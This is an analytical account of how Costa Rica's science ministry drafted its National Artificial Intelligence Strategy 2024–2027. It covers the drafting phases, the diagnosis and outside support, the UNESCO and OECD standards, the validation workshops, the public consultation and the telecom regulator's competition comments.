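# How Costa Rica's science ministry drafted the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2027

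## The ministry, its authors and its five-phase method

Costa Rica's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2027 is the country's first national policy on how to use, develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its name is usually shortened to ENIA, from the Spanish *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. The Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT) published it in Spanish on 24 October 2024 and in English on 3 February 2025. The strategy groups its lines of action into seven themes, called axes, on subjects such as ethics, digital infrastructure, government services and training. A separate action plan gives each line an indicator, a target and a responsible body.

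Several versions of the text exist. The published strategy, MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024), is numbered 2.6 and dated 23 August 2024 on its cover but labelled "Version 1.0" on its credits page. The higher number presumably counts internal drafts. In the preface to the Spanish edition, MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de Costa Rica* (2024), the ministry calls the text a simplified version and refers readers to its website for the full one. The 12 March version of MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024) is an earlier draft, in which the ministry describes how it worked and mentions a public consultation as a planned step.

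### Why the task fell to MICITT

In Costa Rican government, a *rector* ministry steers policy for a whole sector, including work that other bodies carry out. MICITT's March 2024 draft describes the ministry as the rector of science, innovation and digital transformation, responsible for defining the scope of AI projects. The draft cites the earlier National Science, Technology and Innovation Plan 2022–2027 for the view that AI could give the economy a leap in innovation and added value. Q Costa Rica reported that the minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, credited that plan with helping to make AI a priority. Bogantes told Latin Times that the country had no roadmap specifically for AI when the government of President Rodrigo Chaves took office.

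MICITT's authority over AI seems to have been less settled than its authority over science, since one line of action in the draft is to strengthen the ministry as the governing body for AI. The draft's tables list MICITT among the responsible bodies for 32 of the 35 expected results, but give it sole responsibility for only ten. The other 25 depend at least partly on other ministries, public agencies, universities or municipalities, so much of the strategy depends on whether it can oblige anyone outside MICITT to act.

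### What force the strategy has

The ENIA guides public policy but is not a law, so a company would not break any rule by ignoring it. Bogantes calls it a "public policy document" in her opening message. The planning ministry's manual, *Guía para la elaboración de políticas públicas* (Araya Jiménez, Araya Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2023), defines a public policy as a course of action towards some end, which the state expresses in guidelines, strategic objectives and actions. The manual lists policies separately from laws, decrees and directives.

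Binding rules on AI were a matter for the legislature, which worked on them separately from the strategy. According to TEC's *Comunicación de acuerdo* (2025), a record from the Costa Rica Institute of Technology, a legislative committee sent out a revised bill on AI regulation for comment on 8 October 2024, sixteen days before MICITT published the strategy. Unlike the strategy, another bill, Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la implementación de sistemas de inteligencia artificial (IA)* (2025), would be compulsory throughout the national territory, according to its first article. In the March draft, MICITT left binding rules to the legislators and said it hoped they would design laws connected with the strategy.

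A policy can still bind the public sector to some degree, depending on how the government makes it official. Araya Jiménez and colleagues describe two routes. If a law ordered the policy, the head of the responsible institution presents it in public. If the policy grew out of a problem that the state identified or the public raised, the government issues an executive decree, which gives public bodies a mandate to take part, and the heads of the institutions involved sign letters of commitment. The ENIA seems to have needed a decree, since Bogantes attributes it to the lack of a roadmap and cites no law that required one. Yet her message, the credits page and the executive summary of the published strategy don't mention a decree. If the government did not issue one, MICITT has to rely on persuasion for many of the results for which it shares responsibility with others.

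Public budgets are tied to the National Development Plan, not to the ENIA. *Elaboración, aprobación y modificación del Plan Nacional de Desarrollo*, a 2015 decree issued by the president and the planning minister, states that Costa Rican law links budgets to the plan's objectives and targets. Each government draws up its plan in its first months, and a minister can later ask the planning ministry (MIDEPLAN) to add a new programme. Under the decree as issued, nobody may change the plan in a government's last year. Chaves's term ended in May 2026, so a minister who wanted to add something from the ENIA after its publication had about seven months to do it.

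The science plan links the ENIA loosely to the planning system. MICITT states in the draft that the strategy's priorities are in line with the plan, and both run to 2027. The monitoring section also lists control over the implementation of the science plan among the aims of following up the ENIA. Either the ministry meant to track the two together, or someone copied the sentence from the plan without adapting it. Alignment with the plan adds no legal force to the ENIA either way.

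MICITT has since described the strategy in stronger terms. In the slide presentation *Gobernar la IA para acelerar el desarrollo sostenible*, Bogantes Zamora and Salazar, the minister and the United Nations resident coordinator, call the ENIA a directive that runs through the whole state apparatus and say it is not one ministry's agenda. This is a reasonable statement of ambition, since the lines of action do reach across government, but it gives the strategy more legal standing than the planning manual allows for a policy on its own.

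### The people credited

The credits page of MICITT's published strategy credits Bogantes and Orlando Vega Quesada, the deputy minister for science, technology and innovation, with general direction. It lists a technical team of three: Marlon Ávalos Elizondo, who ran the directorate for research, development and innovation; Antonette Williams Barnett, who led the planning secretariat; and Margarita Vargas Ramos, who advised the minister. Thirteen more members of staff make up a wider team. Only Ávalos is listed under "Writing and layout". The page also has 25 acknowledgements, six to the ministry's own units and the rest to bodies such as the data protection agency, business chambers and UNESCO, but it does not list what any of them contributed. The March draft has no credits page, only a note on its cover that the text includes comments from the vice-ministry of science.

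In MICITT's *Remisión del Informe Final de Gestión* (2026), the end-of-term report he submitted in April 2026, Ávalos writes that his directorate led the design, launch and implementation of the ENIA. Officials use such reports to list their achievements, and the dates in this one limit how much of the design he could have led. He took up his post on 1 November 2023, about a year after the diagnosis on which the strategy rests and less than three months before the validation workshops, where invited participants met in person to review the text. He first ran the ministry's innovation directorate. The directorate of research, development and innovation was formed by a merger on 16 September 2024, more than three weeks after the date on version 2.6. These dates are consistent with his being credited as a writer, but other people did the early analysis.

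### The five phases

MICITT divides the making of the strategy into five phases in the March draft, without giving dates for any of them.

In phase 1 the ministry was to identify the existing policy framework by studying the actors, plans and legal instruments that bore on AI. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) supported this work, which also covered other countries' AI strategies, and representatives of the relevant sectors reviewed it. The IDB's support led to a diagnosis in the second half of 2022, which analysed strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The draft names eleven of the documents consulted, including the 1943 labour code, the constitution, the science plan, the UNESCO and OECD texts on AI, and a Vatican roadmap on ethics and disruptive technologies. The roadmap dates from 2023, so the reading continued after the diagnosis. The list omits the 2011 data protection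 law, although the draft discusses that law's weaknesses later.

Phase 2, planning, was meant to turn this material into national priorities and thematic areas. An expert committee on AI and sector representatives at workshops reviewed the results, which became the draft's strategic framework: four priorities, four specific objectives and seven axes. According to the draft, each objective arises from a priority, but the objective of improving public services with AI is not linked to any. Two priorities, reducing the fiscal deficit and building digital skills, lead to the same objective about skills. Since the text on the fiscal deficit is about making public administration more efficient, the likeliest explanation is that somebody pasted in the wrong objective and the reviewers missed it.

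In phase 3, the strategy was to be written, along with an action plan and a timetable of commitments. The draft provides for three rounds of review in this phase: an expert committee would read the document, validation workshops would adjust the lines of action, and a public consultation would bring further changes. MICITT does not name the committee's members or make clear whether this was the same committee as in phase 2. The March text still shows signs of hasty assembly. A passage on jobs refers to "our results" on the exposure of workers in the United States, but a Costa Rican ministry is unlikely to have done that study. The sentence follows several citations of research on language models and employment, and presumably comes from one of those papers.

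MICITT kept revising the action plan after the strategy was out. Its *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024–2027* (2025) is labelled "March 2025", and a later version is from August 2025. The writing phase therefore overlapped with the two phases that were supposed to follow it.

For phase 4, the launch, the ministry planned to publish the strategy officially and promote it at home and abroad. It assigned no reviewer to this phase and did not plan for a decree or letters of commitment, although the second edition of the planning manual, released in October 2023, already listed making a policy official as the eleventh and last step. As part of the promotion abroad, Costa Rica's national contact point added the strategy to an international register of AI policies, where it appears as OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2025).

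Phase 5 was to measure results with digital tools and draw lessons from the country's first strategy of this kind. Under the draft's monitoring section, MICITT would report every year on progress and obstacles, and an evaluation every two years would cover whether objectives were met, the effect on the country and how the budget was spent. The draft does not assign the evaluation to an outside body. If the count starts from publication, the first yearly report was due in October 2025 and the first evaluation in October 2026.

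| Phase | Dates | Where the dates come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying existing policy | Second half of 2022, with reading into 2023 | Diagnosis and list of documents in the draft (MICITT) |
| 2. Planning | No stated date; probably 2023 | Web pages that the authors of the draft consulted in May and August 2023 (MICITT) |
| 3. Writing | Workshops, late January to early February 2024; draft, 12 March 2024; version 2.6, 23 August 2024; action plan, still under revision in August 2025 | Draft (MICITT), published strategy (MICITT) and action plan (MICITT) |
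| 4. Launch | 24 October 2024 (Spanish); 3 February 2025 (English) | Credits page (MICITT) |
| 5. Measuring results | Yearly reports and two-yearly evaluations, with no stated start | Monitoring section of the draft (MICITT) |

The phase 2 date is the least well supported in the table because it is based on the bibliography, which shows that somebody was gathering material in those months but not when the ministry settled its priorities.

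### The two outside standards

The strategy draws on two international texts more than on any others. One is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. Bustillos, Murillo and colleagues (2024) describe it as a global standard that all 193 member states approved. It starts from ethical values and principles and applies them to policy areas such as data governance, the environment, gender equality, work, culture and education. Governments choose how to carry it out because it is not a treaty. Costa Rica's agreement with UNESCO, reported in The Tico Times' *In Central America Costa Rica will be the first country to implement* (2023), came a year before the draft.

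The other text is the AI Principles, adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes Costa Rica. The principles are that AI should serve inclusive growth, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. MICITT's published strategy also uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

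The March draft sets out six guiding principles of its own and usually ends each by matching it to the UNESCO and OECD texts. Human dignity, equality, transparency and confidentiality have a counterpart in both. For human oversight, the draft cites only UNESCO's rule that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to a machine. The protection of intellectual property has no match in either. Some of the pairings are loose. For example, the draft ties confidentiality, which is about keeping personal information private, to the OECD's principle of transparency and explainability.

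## Diagnosis and international support, 2022–2023

### The IDB-backed study

The IDB paid for the consultancies behind the 2022 study of internal strengths and weaknesses and external opportunities and threats. According to MICITT's March 2024 draft, representatives of the public and private sectors reviewed the study at two workshops. MICITT does not state how many people attended, which organisations they represented or whether the study changed as a result. Academics may have attended on behalf of the public universities, but MICITT does not mention civil society in its description of the workshops, although the draft includes a table of relevant civil society actors elsewhere.

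Two procurement notices from the Inter-American Development Bank belonged to a single project on responsible AI in Costa Rica. *Construcción del diagnóstico y la identificación de prioridades para la Estrategia Nacional* was for a diagnosis and a set of priorities for the strategy, and *Marco orientador del uso ético de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* was for a framework on the ethical use of AI. The diagnosis is presumably the 2022 study. The ethical framework is harder to trace, since MICITT links the draft's guiding principles to Costa Rican law, UNESCO and the OECD, not to a consultant's report. The ministry names no consultants in its method chapter either, so it is unclear who did the work, when, and for how much.

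Most of the figures in MICITT's summary of the study come from work that other organisations had already published.

| Category | Finding | Origin that MICITT gives |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | AI could raise yearly GDP growth from 3.5% to between 5.6% and 7.8% | Microsoft, 2019 |
| Opportunity | 75% of multinational service companies in the country had begun to use AI | CINDE, which promotes foreign investment |
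| Threat | 13 of 267 public institutions had reached high digital maturity, and 32.2% had formal processes for managing innovation | Comptroller General, 2022 |
| Strength | High-technology goods made up 15.7% of manufactured exports | None |
| Weakness | Spending on research and development was 0.37% of GDP, against a recommended 2.5% | IDB, 2020 |
| Weakness | The yearly growth rate of engineering and technology graduates fell to −14.5% in 2020 | Hipatia, a database of professionals |

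Only about 5% of the institutions in the Comptroller's digital maturity index were at a high level. This figure matters most for the ENIA because most of the strategy's expected results depend partly on institutions outside MICITT. MICITT lists low digital maturity as a threat, in a passage about officials who see AI as an unnecessary expense, but it would fit better among the weaknesses because it describes the state's own capacity. The ministry had experienced the problem itself in April 2022, when a ransomware attack hit it and 29 other public bodies and the attackers demanded $20 million.

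Some of the other numbers are less reliable. Microsoft sells AI, so it had an interest in a high growth forecast. MICITT also misquotes the forecast in a later chapter, as a 7.8% rise in GDP itself. An economy that grew by 7.8% a year instead of 3.5% would be about 50% bigger after ten years. The fall in graduates is from the first year of the pandemic and may not reflect a trend.

The chapter also contains material from after 2022. Its section on jobs cites a 2023 OECD employment report, so somebody updated the text after the study, and the people at the two workshops probably did not review all of it.

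### The February 2023 event and the UNESCO letter

MICITT publicly opened the drafting process at an event called "Towards an Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Costa Rica". *Hacia una normativa sobre la inteligencia artificial (ia)* (Bustillos Ortega, Murillo Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) dates the event to February 2023. According to The Tico Times, attendees included the health ministry, UNESCO's San José office, the IDB, the bank's AI initiative fAIr LAC and the National Center for High Technology (CeNAT), a research centre.

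QCostarica's *Costa Rica seeks to become a Central American Hub for AI*, which carries the ministry's account of the day, refers to a report with proposed objectives and axes. Consultants and officials had therefore outlined the strategy before UNESCO signed anything, and almost a year before the validation workshops.

That structure still changed. The aims in February 2023 included turning Costa Rica into a Central American hub through alliances with large companies. By March 2024 MICITT had four specific objectives, on ethical and legal frameworks, skills, research and public services. It had kept skills and public services from the earlier aims, dropped the hub, and made rules for AI a separate objective. UNESCO's advice could explain the new emphasis on rules, but another cause may be the rapid progress of language models such as those behind ChatGPT. In the draft's introduction, MICITT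 links that progress to the balance between competitiveness and social protection.

Accounts of the agreement with UNESCO differ in how binding they make it sound. The Tico Times calls it a letter of commitment, in which both parties undertook to develop a national AI policy, support workshops and identify AI projects. MICITT's annual report, *Memoria Institucional 2022-2023*, uses the weaker term "declaration of intent". UNESCO was to support and advise the ministry, emphasizing ethical principles. Bogantes committed the country to joining a network of early adopters of the UNESCO Recommendation. None of the three accounts of the signing mentions the RAM.

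The workshops took place in early 2024, but it is less clear what happened to the plan to identify projects. In February 2023 the ministry planned a stage to set up a bank of AI projects, with criteria for including them in the strategy. The five phases in the March 2024 draft repeat several of the other planned stages almost word for word but leave out the project bank. The draft's method chapter therefore seems to be partly an edited version of the 2023 plan, which makes it weaker evidence of what the ministry did.

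The health minister, Alexei Carrillo, spoke at the event, and MICITT wrote in its annual report that the ENIA would give priority to AI in the health sector. The draft's analysis of opportunities treats health as a priority sector, with examples such as the national digital health record, but none of the draft's four priorities or seven axes is about health.

### CAF, fAIr LAC and CeNAT

The Tico Times reported that CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, also supported the strategy. In MICITT's *Memoria Institucional 2023-2024*, the section on a joint arrangement between the ministry, CAF and UNESCO lists one consultant, who contributed to the strategy during 2023 at a cost of about $13,000. By comparison, Korea spent around $360,000 that year on a digital governance centre in Costa Rica, according to the same report. MICITT does not specify what the consultant wrote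 or how CAF and UNESCO split the cost.

CAF may have had more influence through its publications. The draft cites a 2021 CAF study when discussing what AI can do for government, and again when discussing the risks of crime, job losses and biased data. The deputy science minister's diary for October 2023, published by MICITT (2023), lists a meeting with CAF consultants on the 20th, but it was about digital transformation, for which the ministry had a separate strategy.

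fAIr LAC and CeNAT were closer to the work. MICITT wrote in its 2022–2023 report that it had begun to formulate the ENIA in coordination with both. fAIr LAC also brought in other organisations: Vanessa Gibson of CINDE said at the event that her organisation had used the fAIr LAC network to build a group of allies for the strategy. CINDE thus helped to promote the strategy and also supplied one of the figures in the diagnosis. In the published text, MICITT (2024) also thanks fAIr LAC.

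CeNAT's director, Esteban Meneses, argued at the event that the country needed an entity to speed up joint work on AI. CeNAT presented a pilot plan, prepared with fAIr LAC, for a National Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LaNIA) that would train people, raise awareness and develop AI projects. Thirteen months later, MICITT included LaNIA in its draft's table of relevant public bodies and gave it the task of promoting the national AI ecosystem. Of the outside proposals from this period, LaNIA is the one that most clearly reached the text. MICITT writes that LaNIA "arises with" the ENIA, which credits the strategy with an idea that CeNAT and fAIr LAC had already proposed.

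### The missed date

The Tico Times reported that the strategy should be ready in August 2023. MICITT published it fourteen months later and does not seem to have publicly explained the delay. Several causes are plausible, but the ministry's documents do not directly support any of them.

The timetable allowed only six months for the writing, the action plan and the workshops, and the ministry was working on other strategies at the same time. It launched one on digital transformation on 31 August 2023, the month the ENIA was due, and one on cybersecurity on 13 November. In early 2023, 17 of the ministry's 145 posts were vacant. Ávalos, who is credited with the writing, did not join until November.

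OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of the period when the IDB-backed study took place, so a diagnosis from that year would have looked dated by the following summer. The draft's added passages on generative AI and jobs show that the ministry revised its material, but not how long the revision took.

### How UNESCO's readiness assessment works

UNESCO launched the RAM in December 2022, about two months before the San José event. It is a questionnaire that helps a government find out how prepared it is to use AI ethically, and where its laws, institutions and skills fall short. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) divides the questions into five dimensions, after a few general ones on matters such as which ministry is responsible for AI:

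- **Legal and regulatory:** laws on data protection, public procurement and access to information, and the national AI strategy if there is one.
- **Social and cultural:** inclusion, public trust, the environment, health and culture.
- **Economic:** the labour market, company spending on AI services, and investment.
- **Scientific and educational:** research, AI specialists, school curricula and public courses.
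- **Technological and infrastructural:** internet access, technical standards, data centres and the quality of official statistics.

Some questions require a number, such as AI-related doctorates per head of population, and others a written answer. For a national strategy, the assessors must establish whether a diverse team wrote it, whether academics, businesses and civil society had a say, and whether it has a budget and provisions for monitoring. A RAM carried out after the drafting would therefore have been useful evidence on participation in the ENIA.

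UNESCO sets out seven steps, which countries can adapt. First, it selects a country, in consultation with its field offices or at the government's request. Second, it seeks high-level political support and forms a national team from its own staff, ministries, universities, civil society and the private sector. Third, a local consultant may be hired to coordinate the team and compile the answers. Fourth, UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, where the participants agree on a work plan. Fifth, a workshop is held halfway through to deal with missing data. Sixth, a wider group comments on the draft country report at a final workshop. Seventh, UNESCO publishes the finished report.

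The report summarises the country's position on each dimension and includes a roadmap, which proposes institutions to create or strengthen. UNESCO does not use the results to rank countries. Governments can repeat the exercise to measure their progress.

### Whether Costa Rica carried it out

No completed RAM report for Costa Rica appears to be public. Countries that have finished the assessment usually have a published report. In Chile, UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy for about a year to produce the 57-page *Chile* (2023). UNESCO also produced a report with El Salvador's national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. According to ILIA's *RAM Methodology*, a page from the Latin American AI index, fourteen countries in the region were implementing the RAM. Costa Rica could be one of them without having finished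 the assessment.

Costa Rica probably did not complete a full assessment before drafting the strategy. If the RAM took Chile about a year, Costa Rica could hardly have finished one and written a strategy from the results between February and August 2023. The later delay left enough time, but the March 2024 draft shows no sign of the RAM's five dimensions, and its analysis keeps the structure of the IDB-backed study. The draft does cite a 2023 UNESCO source for a sentence about the country's commitment to ethical principles, but that source seems more likely to be the February letter than an assessment.

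One statement suggests otherwise. In *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs*, Salazar Canelos writes that the United Nations supported Costa Rica through assessments of its AI readiness, which informed the national strategy. As the UN's resident coordinator, he was in a position to know, and the RAM would fit his description, but he does not name the assessments. The 2026 slides by Bogantes Zamora and Salazar list only one diagnosis among the UN's contributions, which is not the RAM, and UNESCO's entry is an online course with Oxford.

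UNESCO's documented influence on the drafters came through its Recommendation, its advice and one shared consultant. The RAM may have had some undocumented influence, but the draft's references to UNESCO don't show that it did.

### AILA, the later diagnosis

The diagnosis in the slides is the AI Landscape Assessment (AILA), a tool of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). AILA is separate from the RAM, though both come from the UN system and examine a country's laws, skills and institutions. AILA has three pillars: the national AI ecosystem, the government's use of AI, and the ethical and regulatory framework. Ávalos Elizondo (2026) writes in *Informe Final de Gestión de la Dirección de Investigación, Desarrollo e Innovación* that MICITT and UNDP led the assessment together, using technical analysis, surveys and workshops. His section on AI does not mention the RAM.

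AILA came too late to shape the ENIA. Ávalos was still waiting for the final report on 30 April 2026, eighteen months after the strategy came out. If AILA is one of the assessments Salazar Canelos had in mind, he has the order of events wrong. AILA seems to be part of UNDP's recent work with governments in the region. Joint SDG Fund's *Guatemala Advances Toward Inclusive and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers an AILA workshop in Guatemala and a wider UNDP programme, the AI Sprint, which began in 2025.

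## Workshops and public consultation, January to May 2024

### The validation workshops

MICITT sought outside opinions on the strategy twice in early 2024. It invited about a hundred people to in-person workshops between the last week of January and the first week of February, and on 22 March it opened the draft to public comment.

According to MICITT's March draft, workshop participants came from the public and private sectors, civil society, academia and international organisations. The mix was broader than at the 2022 workshops on the IDB-backed study. Two organisations supported the 2024 workshops: the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, and the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA), based near San José. The draft does not specify whether they paid for the workshops, provided rooms or led the discussions.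 Neither is mainly a technology organisation, so their help was probably practical.

The ministry also doesn't say how many workshops there were, where they took place or how many people came from each sector. A hundred people are enough for a serious discussion, but without a breakdown by sector, readers can't tell whether most of them were officials.

Workshop participants reviewed an earlier version of the strategy than the 12 March draft, which MICITT finished about five weeks after the last workshop. The earlier version does not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell which of the participants' requests, if any, are already in the March draft.

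### What participants asked for

MICITT summarises the discussions in eight entries, although the strategy has seven axes. The axis on institutions and governance appears twice with different requests, perhaps because two groups discussed it. MICITT numbers digital infrastructure as axis 7 in its entry but as axis 3 in the rest of the draft, so it may have renumbered the axes after the workshops.

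| Axis | Main requests |
|---|---|
| 1. Responsibility and ethics | Flexible rules that protect vulnerable groups; more awareness of AI among the public and legislators; AI education from an early age |
| 2. Regional coordination | Technological knowledge outside the metropolitan area; a leading role for the regions |
| 3. Digital infrastructure | Local computing capacity; more equal internet access; attention to AI's environmental impact |
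| 4. Smart government | Retraining and mental health support for workers; more open data |
| 5. Training | New degree courses; training beyond IT departments; clear and realistic lines of action |
| 6. Data | Common protocols for sensitive databases; a stronger data protection agency |
| 7. Institutions and governance | A national technical committee on AI; oversight bodies in the evaluation; inclusion of local governments; an adequate budget |

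Much of this summary is about what the strategy or the country lacked, although the ministry introduces it as a list of opportunities and strengths. None of the requests is attributed to a person or a sector, so one participant's remark could appear next to something the whole room agreed on. The summary records no disagreements, though the participants may have had some. Under ethics, they wanted schools to teach pupils about ethical dilemmas in AI, and under training they wanted the basic curriculum to encourage a positive view of AI. A school could do both, but the lessons would be rather different.

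Participants wanted the data protection agency, PRODHAB, to have more capacity and technical skill so that it could support the ENIA. The draft gives PRODHAB a demanding role that includes helping to write rules and taking up cases of unethical AI use. But MICITT acknowledges in the draft that the data protection law lacks the sanctions and precautionary measures needed to deal with misuse of personal data. More staff and training would not solve that problem, because only the legislature can change the law.

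Participants proposed a technical committee, probably meaning a body to write standards for AI. The summary lists the proposal just after the technical standards of INTECO, the national standards body, which calls the groups that draft its standards "national technical committees". The draft separately planned an executive committee to lead the strategy, chaired by MICITT, with members from business, academia, civil society and education. Participants also wanted oversight bodies to help evaluate the ENIA so that the result would be objective. They may have been thinking of the Comptroller General, but the summary names no specific body.

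The call for realistic lines of action is the most direct criticism of the text in the summary, and it seems fair given the March draft. In that draft, MICITT still planned to have a framework for governing AI, in line with international standards, in 2024, but the strategy did not come out until October of that year. In the discussion of infrastructure, participants asked for a detailed action plan with clear objectives, responsibilities and indicators of success. The tables in the March draft have dates and responsible bodies but no column for indicators, which MICITT left to the separate action plan.

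On computing capacity, participants said that the region could not host AI models and tended to consume technology instead of building its own infrastructure. They also asked how the country should manage data held on foreign supercomputers. They suggested starting with PRIS-Lab at the University of Costa Rica, CeNAT and the Costa Rica Institute of Technology. The summary does not specify how much computing power they wanted, so the request is difficult to cost. It could mean anything from a university server that runs a small open model to the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a leading one.

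**Public employees.** The discussion of smart government covered the fear that AI would take people's jobs. Participants thought many jobs would change or disappear while new ones appeared, and they wanted the ENIA to include plans for retraining and continuing professional development. They also raised the stress and anxiety that automation can cause. MICITT reports that participants saw missing data and the absence of open data in some institutions as among the biggest obstacles to better public services. This is consistent with the Comptroller General's finding that few institutions were digitally mature.

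For work in the regions, participants suggested using the national training institute (INA) and the Smart Community Centres (CECI), which MICITT started in 2006 to give communities internet access. In the draft, the ministry preferred to base its regional working groups on its newer community innovation laboratories (LINC), which have equipment such as 3D printers. Ávalos Elizondo later wrote that the older centres, with their focus on basic digital literacy, no longer met the country's needs. He may be right about the teaching, but participants had reason to suggest the centres, since by his figures 126 were active, while the laboratory programme began with seven sites.

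### Who took part

MICITT does not seem to have published an attendance list. The closest substitute is the list of 25 bodies that MICITT thanks in the published strategy.

| Sector | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 9 | Six MICITT units, PRODHAB, the Central Bank and the Costa Rican Promoter of Innovation and Research |
| Business and professions | 6 | The technology chambers CAMTIC and Infocom, the Chamber of Industries, the Cybersec Cluster, the college of computing professionals and INTECO |
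| Academia | 2 | The National Council of Rectors (CONARE) and the University for Peace |
| Civil society | 1 | Paniamor Foundation |
| International bodies | 7 | IDB, fAIr LAC, CAF, UNESCO, the OECD, IICA and KAS |

Some of these bodies could go in another row. INTECO is a private non-profit association, the college of computing professionals regulates a profession, and the University for Peace has a United Nations mandate. fAIr LAC belongs to the IDB, so there are really six international organisations. Even if INTECO and the college counted as civil society, only three of the 25 would be domestic civil society groups.

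Paniamor is a Costa Rican organisation that works for the rights of children and adolescents. It could speak with authority about AI in schools or children's privacy, but less so about jobs or regional inequality. The list has no trade union, consumer group, Indigenous organisation or disability organisation. The absence of unions stands out because participants discussed the fears of public employees, whose unions would have had a direct interest in any retraining plan. The list also omits local governments, the education ministry and INA, although the draft made INA responsible for several results on training.

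The acknowledgements are weak evidence of who took part, and weaker evidence of who influenced the text. MICITT presumably thanked KAS and IICA for supporting the workshops and the IDB for its consultancies. Other bodies may have sent detailed comments, or only one person to one meeting. The list also seems incomplete. If all hundred participants had come from the 19 listed bodies outside MICITT, each body would have sent about five people, so other organisations probably attended. The list omits the telecommunications regulator, SUTEL, although it sent the ministry an eleven-page report in April.

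In the presentation of the published strategy, MICITT states that it validated the ENIA jointly with the public sector, civil society, the private sector and academia. The acknowledgements at least partly support this for the other three sectors, but for civil society the claim depends on one foundation and an unknown number of workshop participants. In the March draft, MICITT writes that civil society should pass on the concerns of communities and provide independent scrutiny of government strategies, but its table of relevant actors names no specific civil society organisations, only types of group such as local non-governmental organisations and community groups.

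### How the public consultation worked

SUTEL's *Acuerdo 024-011-2024* (2024), a decision by the regulator's council, gives 22 March as the consultation's opening date. SUTEL sent its comments to the ministry's innovation e-mail address on 11 April. In the cover letter, *Informe sobre la propuesta de "Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027"* (2024), the council's president writes that she is sending them to meet the consultation deadline, but she does not give its date.

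The consultation probably closed on 11 April or soon after. The president signed the letter at 3.11 that afternoon, ten minutes before the first of three authors signed the report, which suggests that they were in a hurry. The consultation had opened twenty days earlier, but that period included Holy Week, when many public offices in Costa Rica close, which left about ten working days.

Ten working days was also the length of an earlier MICITT consultation, on its digital transformation strategy in June 2023. That one is much better documented. In MICITT's *Consulta pública no vinculante de la Estrategia de Transformación Digital 2023-2027* (2023), the ministry describes how it posted the text on its consultations page, e-mailed everyone who had helped to write it, and supplied a spreadsheet for comments. The University of Costa Rica passed the notice on to its deans and directors. Five organisations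 replied:

- CAMTIC and Infocom, the two technology chambers
- the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC)
- the Red Cross
- ECIJA, a law firm

MICITT answered each comment and stated whether it had changed the text. For example, it accepted ECLAC's updated description of a regional digital agenda. It turned down a request from ECLAC's planning institute to include proposals for new governance structures, saying these first had to go through the proper national procedure. Some answers were careless. When the planning institute praised the document for having indicators and targets, the ministry replied that it had inserted the suggested text, although the institute had not suggested any.

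No comparable report on the ENIA consultation appears to be public, nor does a count of the comments. The ministry had experience with such reports, and Antonette Williams Barnett, who reviewed the 2023 report as head of planning, was also on the ENIA technical team. But a different directorate had run the earlier consultation, and its practices may not have spread to the innovation staff.

In his 2026 report, Ávalos Elizondo describes the making of the ENIA as participatory and multisectoral, and mentions consultations, technical workshops and specialised validations, but his section on the strategy gives no attendance figures or names of contributors. Elsewhere in the report, he does give attendance figures for workshops on open science, which had 50 participants, 28 in person and 22 online.

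SUTEL's submission is the only one that appears to be public. CAMTIC and Infocom commented in 2023 and are both thanked in the ENIA, so they may well have commented again. Universities and civil society groups could also have written to the ministry without publishing their letters. The low response in 2023 suggests that the total may have been small, but public interest in AI was much greater when the ENIA came out.

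### SUTEL's submission

SUTEL regulates telecommunications and enforces competition law in the sector. Its competition directorate explains why it commented on an AI strategy in *Informe sobre la propuesta de Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024). MICITT's draft treats telecommunications networks as one of the technologies on which AI depends, so the strategy could affect the markets that SUTEL oversees. The law also allows SUTEL to give opinions on proposed public measures without being asked.

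The directorate normally assesses new rules with a guide that SUTEL approved in September 2022. It judged the guide unsuitable here because the draft strategy lacked specific elements and was meant to inform decisions rather than regulate. Instead, it considered more generally whether the strategy promoted competition. National strategies are usually less precise than regulations, which partly explains the lack of detail, but workshop participants had also asked for clearer lines of action.

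#### The risks and the six principles

SUTEL expected AI to help companies offer personalised services and to help competition authorities detect illegal conduct. It worried that companies could use algorithms to fix prices together, charge customers different prices unfairly or favour their own products. It was also concerned about access to data, because a new company needs data to build a competitive AI system and established companies may already control it.

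The regulator therefore proposed six principles for the rules that would follow from the strategy:

1. **Regulatory impact:** the benefits of a rule should exceed its costs, including the burden on small and new companies.
2. **Competition:** the government should choose the option that disturbs the market least, and involve competition authorities when rules affect competition.
3. **Legal certainty:** rules should be clear, and the government should identify which of them need the status of law.
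4. **Neutrality:** similar activities should face similar rules, and companies that control essential resources, including data, should give others fair access.
5. **Innovation:** measures should be proportionate to specific risks.
6. **Flexibility:** regulators should be cautious while the technology is still changing.

Some of SUTEL's positions would be difficult to combine. Clear, settled rules give companies certainty but are harder to revise than flexible ones. SUTEL also cites the internet as a technology that developed well because it was free of restrictions, yet its neutrality principle could require the state to make dominant companies share data. Both positions are defensible, but SUTEL does not say which should prevail when they conflict, and a ministry would need to know.

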